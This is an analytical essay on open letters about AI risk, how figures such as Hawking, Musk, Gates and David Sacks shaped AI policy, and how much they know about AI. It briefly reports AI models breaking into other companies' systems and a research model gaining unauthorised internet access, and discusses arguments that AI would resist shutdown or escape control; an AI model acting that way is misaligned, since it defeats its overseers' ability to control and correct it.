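Even a sincere signature is evidence about AI only if the signatory knows something about the subject. FLI advertised five Nobel laureates as signatories in 2025. Hinton pioneered neural networks, but John Mather and Frank Wilczek are physicists, Daron Acemoğlu is an economist and Beatrice Fihn led a campaign against nuclear weapons. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) made better use of laureates in July 2026 with a statement on how AI could transform the economy, which leading economists organised and sixteen Nobel laureates signed.

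A list of names also cannot show the balance of opinion, because it leaves out everyone who declined to sign. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, circulated a letter whose signatories rejected what Fortune (2023) called Musk and Altman's doomsday predictions. Readers could not tell from the two lists which view was more common among experts, which would require a survey of randomly chosen researchers.

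The totals are even less informative, since most of the later names come from the general public. *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (AFP, 2025) counted just over 700 signatories to the superintelligence statement in October 2025. The figure of 134,015 comes from a list of letters that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published in 2026. It may include people who signed through Eko, a campaigning website, with less checking, as *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) suggested on launch day. Counts of the pause letter's signatures also conflict. Struckman and Kupiec reported over 50,000 within two months, but FLI claimed only "more than 30,000" that September. The larger number probably includes names that FLI had not yet checked.

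Some signatures deserve extra weight because the signatory took a risk by signing. SiliconANGLE (2025) found two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among those calling for a ban on superintelligence, which their employers were trying to build. By contrast, Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed the pause letter when a pause would have held back a larger competitor. He then tweeted that he did not think six months was the best idea.

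Signatures can also change what people are willing to say. The Center for AI Safety wanted its statement to create "common knowledge", which means that people know something and know that others know it too. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she thinks her colleagues would laugh. If she then sees their names on a list, she knows she can speak, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. The signatures of AI researchers such as Hinton and Bengio would reassure her much more than a prince's.

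### Fake signatures and Musk's real one

The pause letter first circulated with the names of people who had not signed it. According to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, they included the Chinese president Xi Jinping, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Altman, whose own company the letter asked to stop work. Pirate Wires' *Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* also found Gates and the rapper Ja Rule among the names.

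FLI removed the false names and stopped displaying new ones until it had checked them. It said somebody had shared the letter on social media before the agreed publication time, and that some names had been "maliciously added". FLI now verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a member of staff review each published signature. The false names damaged the credibility of the list, though not the argument for a pause. FLI should have expected impostors in 2023, since the letter depended so heavily on who had signed it.

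Musk's genuine signature caused a different problem by giving people something to discuss other than the proposal. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* identified the whole campaign by his name. In the same report, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose research the letter cited, called it "pretty rich" for the owner of Twitter to sign a warning about misinformation. Others accused him of trying to slow down OpenAI.

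Tegmark replied that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter and called the accusation "quite hilarious". According to FLI, its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts including Bengio and Russell, and the other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign. Reuters also corrected its story to describe Musk's foundation as a major donor to FLI, not the primary one. (Carrier Management's description of the foundation as FLI's biggest contributor may repeat the original mistake.)

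This settles who wrote the letter, but not whether Musk, who had a new AI company, stood to gain from it. FLI also benefited from Musk's fame, so it had little basis for complaining when reporters wrote about him.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, raised one of the strongest objections: nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI answered that a pause could apply to any training run above a set amount of computation, which would have been a workable rule. This dispute mattered more than Musk's motives but received far less attention. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Mitchell's co-author Timnit Gebru and her colleagues agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media. They thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these recommendations.

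Struckman and Kupiec noticed that the public heard almost entirely from a few people such as Musk and Tegmark, even though the letter was credible because of signatures from the hundreds of researchers and people in the industry whom FLI had approached weeks before publication. Baeza-Yates was right that the main signatories would attract attention, but most of that attention went to the signatories themselves.

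### Requests and outcomes

The 2015 letter achieved its aim, mostly because one signatory, Elon Musk, could pay for it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said Musk's grants were meant to implement the letter's call. The researchers' names also helped to convince Open Philanthropy.

The pause letter did not achieve the six-month pause it called for. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) instead listed congressional hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European AI law. These followed the letter, but they also followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the institute offered no evidence that the letter caused them. In the same document, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action".

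The letter did better as publicity. Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed wanted it to draw attention, and it did. Public awareness of the risk also rose in early 2023, although the release of GPT-4 may explain the rise equally well.

The one-sentence statement is harder to judge because it asked only that AI risk be made a priority. Politicians soon quoted it, which its organisers could fairly count as a success. The 2025 statement asked for a ban, and no country appears to have adopted one. Tegmark said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but FLI's poll found that 5% supported the current, unregulated approach, and the other 95% may have included people who were unsure. The better figure is the 64% who wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agreed it was safe.

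### The letters of 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence almost word for word, as one of 33 demands that also cover children, monopolies and legal liability. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Bannon and Vardi. A text this broad can unite people who would not agree on a single priority, but readers can learn little from each endorsement about the supporter's view of superintelligence. One organisation signed but noted that some liability provisions needed more work.

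In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,171 initial signatures that asked the American government to support tools for slowing AI development. The signatories knew the technology from their work and were asking for something that might restrict their own employers. Fortune's headline, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), named four companies and no celebrity. But the request was cautious. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later.

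YouTube presenters led another appeal that autumn, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, which calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. It advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, though this counts people more than once if they follow several of the creators. The creators' reasons vary as much as those of the 2023 signatories. One cites the summer's hacking incident, another the environment and a third misinformation.

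Some training did stop in 2026, but open letters had little to do with it. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Altman had publicly backed a slowdown earlier in September, which may have made the decision easier. Still, an 11-day pause at one company to fix a specific failure was much less than the 2023 letter had requested, which was for every laboratory to stop for six months before anything went wrong.

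## Have public figures changed AI policy?

Politicians often quote Hawking and Musk, but nobody has shown that either man's statements changed a binding law. Less famous people, some at organisations supported by rich donors, have had much more effect on policy. They helped write a California bill and a presidential order, although a governor vetoed the bill and a later president revoked the order. David Sacks, who worked in the White House and thinks the danger is exaggerated, has had the clearest effect on American rules of any wealthy technologist.

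### Four kinds of influence

People who say that a public figure "influenced policy" can mean four different things:

- **Quotation:** a politician or official cites the person in a document or debate.
- **Agenda:** officials take up a subject that they would otherwise have left alone.
- **Text:** a measure contains different words because of the person.
- **Binding law:** those words take effect, and companies or officials have to obey them.

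Quotations are easy to find, but showing that a public figure influenced the agenda requires evidence of why officials began work. Showing influence on a policy's text requires drafts, amendments or an account from someone who was present. The table gives the highest level of influence that the evidence supports in each case.

| Case | Furthest influence |
|---|---|
| Hawking in a British parliamentary report, 2016 | Quotation |
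| The early warnings and a European Parliament draft, 2016 | Possibly text, which members later cut |
| Musk's speech to state governors, 2017 | None shown |
| Musk and Gates at a Senate forum, 2023 | None shown |
| Musk's conversation with Rishi Sunak, 2023 | None shown |
| The extinction statement in Ursula von der Leyen's speech, 2023 | Quotation |
| Ian Hogarth and Britain's AI taskforce, 2023 | Agenda |
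| Donor-funded researchers and Joe Biden's AI order, 2023 | Binding text, until January 2025 |
| Musk's support for California's SB 1047, 2024 | None shown |
| The Center for AI Safety and SB 1047, 2024 | Text, and probably part of a later law |
| Marc Andreessen and Donald Trump's AI policy | Probably agenda |
| David Sacks in the White House | Binding rules and orders |
| Gates's call for federal rules, 2026 | None shown so far |

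### What officials did with Hawking's warning

Galanos, who studies technology and expertise, wrote the main academic account of the years from 2014 to 2018. Galanos calls people such as Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", recognised experts in one field who speak with authority in another. The study lists their press statements in chronological order and traces them into government documents from the EU, Britain and the United States. Galanos concluded that the statements had an impact on those documents, and that experts on AI were largely absent from the debates. The summary of a later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, says that Hawking and Musk influenced policy discussion despite having "little to no AI programming knowledge".

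This method can show that a warning came first and that officials knew about it, but not that it changed what they wrote. Some of the documents suggest that officials would have written the same thing without it.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) quotes Hawking once, in its introduction. British MPs repeated his warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", and credited it to "Professor Stephen Hawking and others". The credit did not name Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher among the four people who wrote the warning.

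But Hawking did not prompt the inquiry; the MPs explained that they had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and it had been unable to produce one. They drew conclusions about skills, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, and thought it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses, including academics who worked on robotics and AI. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows, for example, that the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton represented the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

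The MPs' main recommendation was a standing commission on AI. FLI, the existential-risk research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, and a related group had jointly suggested something similar, modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into IVF in the 1980s. Tallinn and Musk had funded some of these organisations' work, and their money may have influenced the recommendation more than Hawking's fame did. But the innovation charity Nesta had also proposed a commission, so the MPs might well have recommended one anyway.

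Members of the European Parliament came closer to adopting Hawking's argument. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, presented the *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*. The draft warned in one of its opening clauses that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, without preparation, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species". Its introduction mentions Frankenstein and the Golem but not Hawking or Musk.

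In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the Parliament's legal committee, the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans linked the clause to the warnings by Gates, Hawking and Musk, which she thought had revived fears of robots "not without justification". She was writing about a finished draft, so her study shows how an informed reader understood the clause, but not where Delvaux got the idea.

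The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) records proposals to delete or soften the clause. Three members, including Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, proposed deleting it. The German conservative Axel Voss wanted to keep the possibility that AI would surpass human capacity but cut everything about control and survival. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". The Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution that members adopted the following February, combined the last two proposals. It mentioned superhuman AI as a long-term possibility and dropped the reference to the survival of the species. Even if the famous warnings inspired Delvaux's clause, its alarming part was removed in less than nine months, and the resolution could only ask the European Commission to propose a law.

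Officials elsewhere considered the warnings and set them aside. In a report published on the same day as the British MPs', Barack Obama's advisers wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". Two years later, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) judged that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane". The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, complained in *Artificial Intelligence?* that the committee might be missing an existential risk, and began its case by naming Hawking, Musk and Gates. The Liberal Democrats' digital spokesperson in the Lords mentioned Musk in PoliticsHome's *The future of Artificial Intelligence*, but to open an article about how the committee had looked further.

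Galanos is therefore right that the expanding experts reached policymakers, but these documents seldom did more than quote them. The claim that AI experts were absent is too strong for the British inquiry, though it may hold elsewhere. Galanos later examined the question more closely in *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence* (2023), which drew on interviews with 25 British AI specialists, and in a separate paper on why so few practitioners take part in AI policy.

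British politicians still cite Hawking, as the chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights did when opening a hearing on AI. Since 2023 they have also been able to cite better-qualified people. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, a peer first cited the Nobel and Turing prize winners who had helped to build AI, then the letter that Musk and Steve Wozniak had signed (*AI Systems*, 2026). Politicians do not always separate the scientists from the technologists. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they have often deferred to an "AI expert community" that mixes computer scientists with technology leaders and think-tank researchers.

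### Meetings with Musk and Gates

Musk has had more access to politicians than almost anyone else who worries about AI. In July 2017 he urged American governors to regulate it early. Doug Ducey of Arizona replied that he was surprised to hear Musk ask for rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk answered that the first task would be to learn more. No governor appears to have acted on his advice.

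States did start to regulate AI soon afterwards, but mostly its everyday uses. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied four debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They found that supporters of regulation kept the backing of both parties partly by recruiting academics, whom both sides found credible. They list technology executives among the advocates who can provoke one side into opposing a proposal. Only about 2% of the legislators they invited took part in the survey, and all four debates ended with a law, so the study offers little evidence about why other bills failed. Still, it suggests that wealthy technologists may not be the best advocates for AI regulation in state legislatures.

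In September 2023 Musk and Gates joined a closed meeting on AI in Washington, along with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, civil rights advocates and more than 60 senators. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The question was so general that people who wanted opposite laws could agree on it. The meeting was part of a series Schumer had announced in June, so AI was already on the Senate's agenda. A later session covered alignment and "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan. Its most specific request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. Congress did not pass a general law on AI safety.

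Musk's conversation with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 2 November 2023 had even less chance of changing policy. They met on stage in London after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By then 28 countries and the EU had signed the summit's declaration, and Sunak had announced a national AI Safety Institute a week earlier. The event gave the summit a great deal of publicity. Musk praised Sunak for inviting China, but Sunak had also made that decision before they spoke.

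Ian Hogarth, a much less famous investor, had more influence in London. Hogarth, who had co-founded the concert website Songkick and invested in AI companies, argued in the Financial Times in April 2023 that governments should slow the race to build "God-like AI". In June Sunak chose him to lead a new £100 million taskforce, which the government had planned partly to build up British AI. Under Hogarth, who agreed to give up his stakes in companies building the most advanced models, it concentrated on testing those models for dangers and became the core of the AI Safety Institute. Sunak was interested in the subject himself and had also met the heads of the leading laboratories, so Hogarth was not solely responsible for this focus. But unlike a celebrity interviewed on a stage, he could hire people and choose what they worked on.

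Musk had his best opportunity to change AI policy in 2025, when he worked for Donald Trump. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) call their alliance perhaps the most striking example of thinking about existential risk meeting political power. But policy moved away from AI safety. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day in office, and in February his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Musk spent four months close to the president without any visible gain for AI safety. He may have argued against the administration's approach in private, or he may have cared more about cutting the federal workforce.

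Gates called for federal rules on AI in September 2026, the month his remark about "a billion deaths" made headlines. Congress does not appear to have passed any in response. Two months is too short to judge, and even if a law followed, it would be hard to credit it to Gates because he joined a debate that was already under way.

### From Brussels to Sacramento

On the day of Schumer's meeting, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite her speech as an example of how the catastrophic story about AI is "materializing in policy decisions". She also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, so the statement may have helped draw attention to that idea. But it was mainly AI researchers and company heads, rather than public figures, who had made the statement newsworthy.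 The EU's main law on AI was also already well advanced, as the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than two years before the statement appeared.

A recital in the final law, the AI Act, lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks from the most powerful models. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that come before the binding articles. FLI, by then funded largely by Buterin's gift, had lobbied since 2021 for the law to cover general-purpose AI. Its lobbying may have contributed, but ChatGPT gave legislators a more obvious reason to add such rules. The Commission later chose specialists, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting of a detailed code of practice.

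California is a better test because outside groups there can formally sponsor bills and help draft them. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the sponsors, and Bareis and colleagues describe the center as a co-drafter. Open Philanthropy had given the center several million dollars. This is therefore a fairly clear case of donors' money influencing the text of a bill, although the bill still depended on Wiener's support and other legislators' votes.

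Musk's support made no visible difference. He wrote on 26 August that it was a tough call but that the state should "probably" pass the bill. By then the state senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener had just made his last major concessions to the industry. The final votes came two and three days after Musk's post. That left the governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

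Opponents cannot be sure that they caused the veto either. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against the bill, but so did OpenAI, Google and Meta, and prominent Democrats including Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Even without lobbying, Newsom would have known that AI companies matter to California's economy.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic danger. The risks it defines include a model escaping its developer's control. Famous people had little to do with SB 53, but the donors who funded the first attempt probably deserve some credit, because some of the same campaign groups worked on both bills. The academics whom Newsom asked for advice after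 the veto probably deserve some too, as does Anthropic, which supported the bill.

### Staff whom donors pay for

Members of Congress have small budgets and few advisers who understand AI. A fellowship lends an office a specialist for a year or so at somebody else's expense. The fellow writes briefings, prepares questions for hearings and may help draft bills. All of this work appears under the politician's name, so a donor who funds fellowships could gain influence without outsiders seeing it.

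In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics objected that the money came from people with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. They feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative dangers and towards licences that only the largest companies could easily obtain. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their opinions, that the offices chose whom to take, and that its funders had no say in placements.

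Horizon's answer deals with crude interference, but people who apply for a fellowship on emerging technology after years in a field funded by the same donor are likely to share some of its assumptions, even if nobody selects for them. On the other hand, an office without a fellow would often get its technical advice from company lobbyists. Politico reported two months later that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a long-established scientific society, which gave much the same defence as Horizon. Neither report identified a law that a fellow had changed.

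The evidence is stronger for RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND's staff had helped draft the order on AI that Biden signed that October, and that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological risks. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of safety tests. RAND said officials had wanted its expertise and that donors did not determine its advice. That may be true, since its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House and was already concerned about AI. But the grants paid for more people to work on the subject.

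This is the most influence that donors' money can be shown to have had in Washington, and it lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked the order. Wiener used the order's threshold in both of his bills, and companies in California now have to obey a rule based on it.

### Sacks and Andreessen

Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen and Thiel's close ties to Vance helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. They offer no evidence, and they are wrong about at least Andreessen, who opposes that focus. He argued in a 2023 essay that AI would save the world, and in a manifesto later that year he named "existential risk" among the ideas behind a campaign to demoralise society. He wants governments to leave AI developers largely alone.

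In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz announced that they were supporting Trump, partly because they disliked Biden's approach to AI. After the election Andreessen said he was spending about half his time at Trump's Florida home, helping with policy and appointments. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at his firm, became a senior White House adviser on AI. Few outsiders have had better access, but it is difficult to say what that access changed. Trump would almost certainly have revoked Biden's order even without Andreessen. He had promised in December 2023 to cancel it, and the Republican platform repeated the promise shortly before Andreessen declared his support.

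Sacks influenced AI policy from inside the government. Trump named him the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. Sacks helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed agencies to remove rules that slowed AI down. The plan also addressed some of the safety field's concerns by supporting tests for threats to national security and research on controlling AI systems.

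Sacks can also point to changes in binding rules. The Biden administration had issued a regulation that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Sacks argued that it would drive friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers, and the Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The chip maker Nvidia had lobbied for the same result, so he shares the credit. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, the task force had to consult Sacks's office about which laws to challenge. No document shows that Musk, Gates or Hawking played a comparable part in any measure to reduce the risk.

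Sacks had a financial interest too. He kept some technology investments under ethics waivers and said he had sold others at considerable cost. His interest deserves the same suspicion as Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, and arguably more, because Sacks was making policy himself rather than paying others to advise on it.

Neither side has done well in Congress. Sacks and Andreessen's firm supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. As of early December 2026, Congress appears to have passed neither a national law that overrides state AI laws nor a general AI safety law. In January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords what the government was doing to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI for its support, but his question only obliged the government to have a minister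 answer it.

The technologists who oppose strict regulation can therefore claim more change in federal rules than people worried about catastrophe can, nearly all of it through Sacks. They achieved it by executive action, which the next president can reverse as quickly as Trump reversed Biden's order. The latter can claim some credit for SB 53, a California law that is harder to undo because an executive order cannot repeal it. Its opponents would have to win in court, persuade Congress to override it, or persuade California's legislature to amend or repeal it.

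## How much do these figures know about AI?

Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Jaan Tallinn are not AI researchers. Hawking knew the argument about superintelligence well but had no experience of building AI. Gates and Tallinn are skilled programmers who have spent years talking to people who build it, and Musk followed DeepMind's work as an investor before he had his own laboratory. Some AI researchers reasonably complained that these men lacked training in the field. Some critics also said, wrongly, that almost nobody except outsiders was worried about AI risk.

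A lack of training in AI matters more for some claims than for others. Hawking offered an argument that anyone can check. When Gates said in September 2026 that AI can already help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, most listeners had to take his word for it, and the public evidence supports only a weaker claim.

### Who could know?

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work as experts do without being able to do it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. To test his own fluency, he and one of these physicists answered the same seven questions, and nine other specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide, and two thought it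 was Collins.

An outsider can come to understand a field very well, but it takes years of conversation with specialists. Reading is not enough, according to Collins and Evans, because specialists know things they seldom write down, such as which published papers their colleagues ignore.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne is more suspicious of outsiders. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he describes experts who judge questions in a field where they lack the evidence, or the skill to assess it. One well-known trespasser is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Galanos's term for people like Hawking, "expanding expert", describes much the same behaviour less critically.

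Ballantyne also points out that many important questions belong to several fields at once, so almost anyone who answers them alone is trespassing in someone else's field. Whether AI could cause human extinction is one such question. A machine-learning researcher can judge what current methods do well. But how fast AI could improve itself depends partly on the economics of research, and whether companies would skip precautions depends on competition and politics. If the danger is an engineered virus, answering the question also requires expertise in biology.

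Forecasting is another separate skill. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at making long-term predictions. He had a reason to play down their authority, since many of them were less worried than he was. But Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the existential-risk movement, has also said that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record" of forecasting. The article quoting Torres, which OODA Loop excerpted, mentions a 2012 study in which experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's.

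A degree in computer science qualifies someone to judge parts of the question. Other people may be better at judging the rest, though this doesn't make a physicist as qualified as an AI researcher.

### The four men by the same criteria

| | Hawking | Musk | Gates | Tallinn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical training | Physics | Physics and economics; taught himself to program | Left Harvard; expert programmer | Physics; expert programmer |
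| Contact with AI researchers | Wrote with Stuart Russell | DeepMind, then OpenAI and xAI | OpenAI since 2016 | Safety groups, DeepMind, Anthropic |
| Claims about existing AI | Few and cautious | Often exaggerated | Mixed | Few |
| Main source of the argument | Good, Omohundro, his co-authors | Bostrom | Musk and others, later his own contacts | Yudkowsky |
| Financial interest in AI | None known | Large | Large, through technology investments | Large |

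Hawking had the least contact with the technology and the least self-interested motives. He rarely said anything specific about existing systems, and his description of them as primitive but useful was fair in 2014. His explanation on Reddit of why a machine without malice could still be dangerous shows that he understood the argument better than his critics assumed.

Musk was better informed about AI than Hawking but less careful. In November 2014 he wrote on the website Edge that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was progressing. He had some basis for this, since DeepMind's programs had taught themselves to play video games and another would soon beat a champion at Go. But he also said he was not referring to narrow AI, and both achievements were narrow. He has exaggerated about his own products too. Tesla announced in 2016 that its new cars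 had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves, and in 2025 Musk admitted that many owners would need a new computer in their cars.

Gates's strongest skill is programming, so he can judge expertly how well AI systems do it. According to a Russian translation from РИА Новости, he told the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein that he was obsessed with writing code from the age of 13 to 24, and that by late 2025 Anthropic's Claude models could program as well as he could. He had also kept his claims modest when there was little progress to report. In a 1995 television clip that Klein played to him, Gates said that there had been almost no progress towards computers that think and that nobody knew when it would come.

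Bill Gates has followed OpenAI closely. In an account excerpted by OODA Loop, he says he challenged the company in mid-2022 to train a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam, including questions it had not trained on. He expected this to take two or three years. That September, OpenAI's model got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right, and an outside expert who also marked its written answers gave it the highest possible grade. Gates chose a good test and watched the result himself, but he was badly wrong about how long it would take, so access to a laboratory does not make someone a reliable forecaster.

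Some of Gates's recent statements are less careful. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he told members of the incoming Congress that there is "no limit to how much better [AI] can become", which nobody knows. He has also said that AI cannot yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Two months before he said this, OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. That incident did not show that they could resist a determined shutdown, but it makes his reassurance sound too confident.

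Gizmodo noted that Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020, but CTV News reported that he acknowledges deep financial ties to the technology industry. He says the profits from his investments will go to his foundation. This makes personal greed an unlikely motive, although the foundation would still benefit if those investments did well. His main proposal is to let open-source models run only on platforms where governments can check their safeguards. This might benefit Microsoft, which owns one of the largest cloud platforms.

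Tallinn comes closest to having interactional expertise in AI safety. He helped write the software behind Skype, came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays around 2009, and has since spent much of his time with safety researchers and the founders of AI companies. But someone who learns a subject from people who are already worried may become fluent in their arguments without hearing the best counterarguments. His investments in DeepMind and Anthropic gave him another set of contacts and a financial stake in the industry he warns about.

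### What AI researchers objected to

Four days after the BBC published Hawking's warning, AFP reported the reactions of several researchers. Nick Bostrom and an anthropologist supported Hawking most clearly, while the AI specialists were mostly unimpressed. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert in Paris, called the warning "over the top" and said Hawking had no data to support it. Mathieu Lafourcade, who worked on language at the University of Montpellier, pointed out that a chess program can beat people without being more intelligent than they are. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at Leeds, thought full AI was many decades away because machines lacked common sense.

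Hawking had not said when full AI would arrive, so his warning was compatible with Cohn's timescale. Ganascia was right about the lack of data, but nobody could have data about a machine that did not exist. Hawking's claim rested on reasoning, so a critic needed to show which step in that reasoning was wrong.

Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, told AFP that evolution had given people a motivation to survive, and that it would be very difficult to build one into a machine. This would be a strong objection if a machine needed a survival instinct to be dangerous. But Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive. If he was right, programmers would not have to add the instinct, and they would have to find a way to stop this reason from guiding the machine's behaviour.

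Other researchers worried about the effect of such talk on their field. Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google before joining the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear of evil AI to a fear of overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, warned that hype had hurt AI research several times before, when results fell short of the promises. He also said that people should think about a machine uprising and design precautions, even if it was very unlikely and very distant. Hawking and Russell had asked for something similar. Both Ng and LeCun worked for companies that wanted to develop AI freely, so their interests deserve the same attention as Musk's.

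Ryan Calo, an expert on robotics law, made the complaint about credentials most directly. In a 2017 essay quoted by The Irish Times (2017), he wrote that nothing in the current literature suggested AI could fully model the intelligence of even a lower mammal. He thought this explained why warnings of an apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who had no formal training in AI. The argument was weak coming from a law professor who was himself making a claim about what AI could do. Bostrom also had a master's degree in computational neuroscience, a neighbouring field.

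Musk used the same tactic that summer. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg said during a live video that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible", and argued that AI would make cars safer and diagnose diseases. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited", but gave no reason to think his own was better. Zuckerberg's examples did not refute Musk's warnings, since a technology can save lives on the roads now and still become dangerous later. Neither man was an AI researcher, and each had a laboratory to promote.

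### Researchers who shared the worry

Calo's "almost exclusively" was wrong. Russell had signed the first newspaper article on equal terms with Hawking, and students around the world had learned AI from his textbook. Readers who doubted Hawking's competence in AI could therefore rely on Russell's. They could not do that with the BBC interview, where Hawking spoke alone and made a bolder claim.

Other specialists expressed concern before Hawking or soon after him. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher in Chicago, called runaway self-improvement "incredibly dangerous". Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, said at FLI's Puerto Rico conference that humans would not control future AI systems.

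Some people who expected superhuman machines were not afraid of them. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, thought machines would surpass people by 2050 and looked forward to it. Individual examples show that some people in the field were worried, but a survey is needed to find out how common the worry was.

This disagreement dates back to at least 1972, when the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Some of them answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cite this poll in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* and report a larger one of their own.

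Müller and Bostrom sent a survey to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then divided 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average probability they gave to catastrophe was 18%, which is not the same as 18% of them expecting one.

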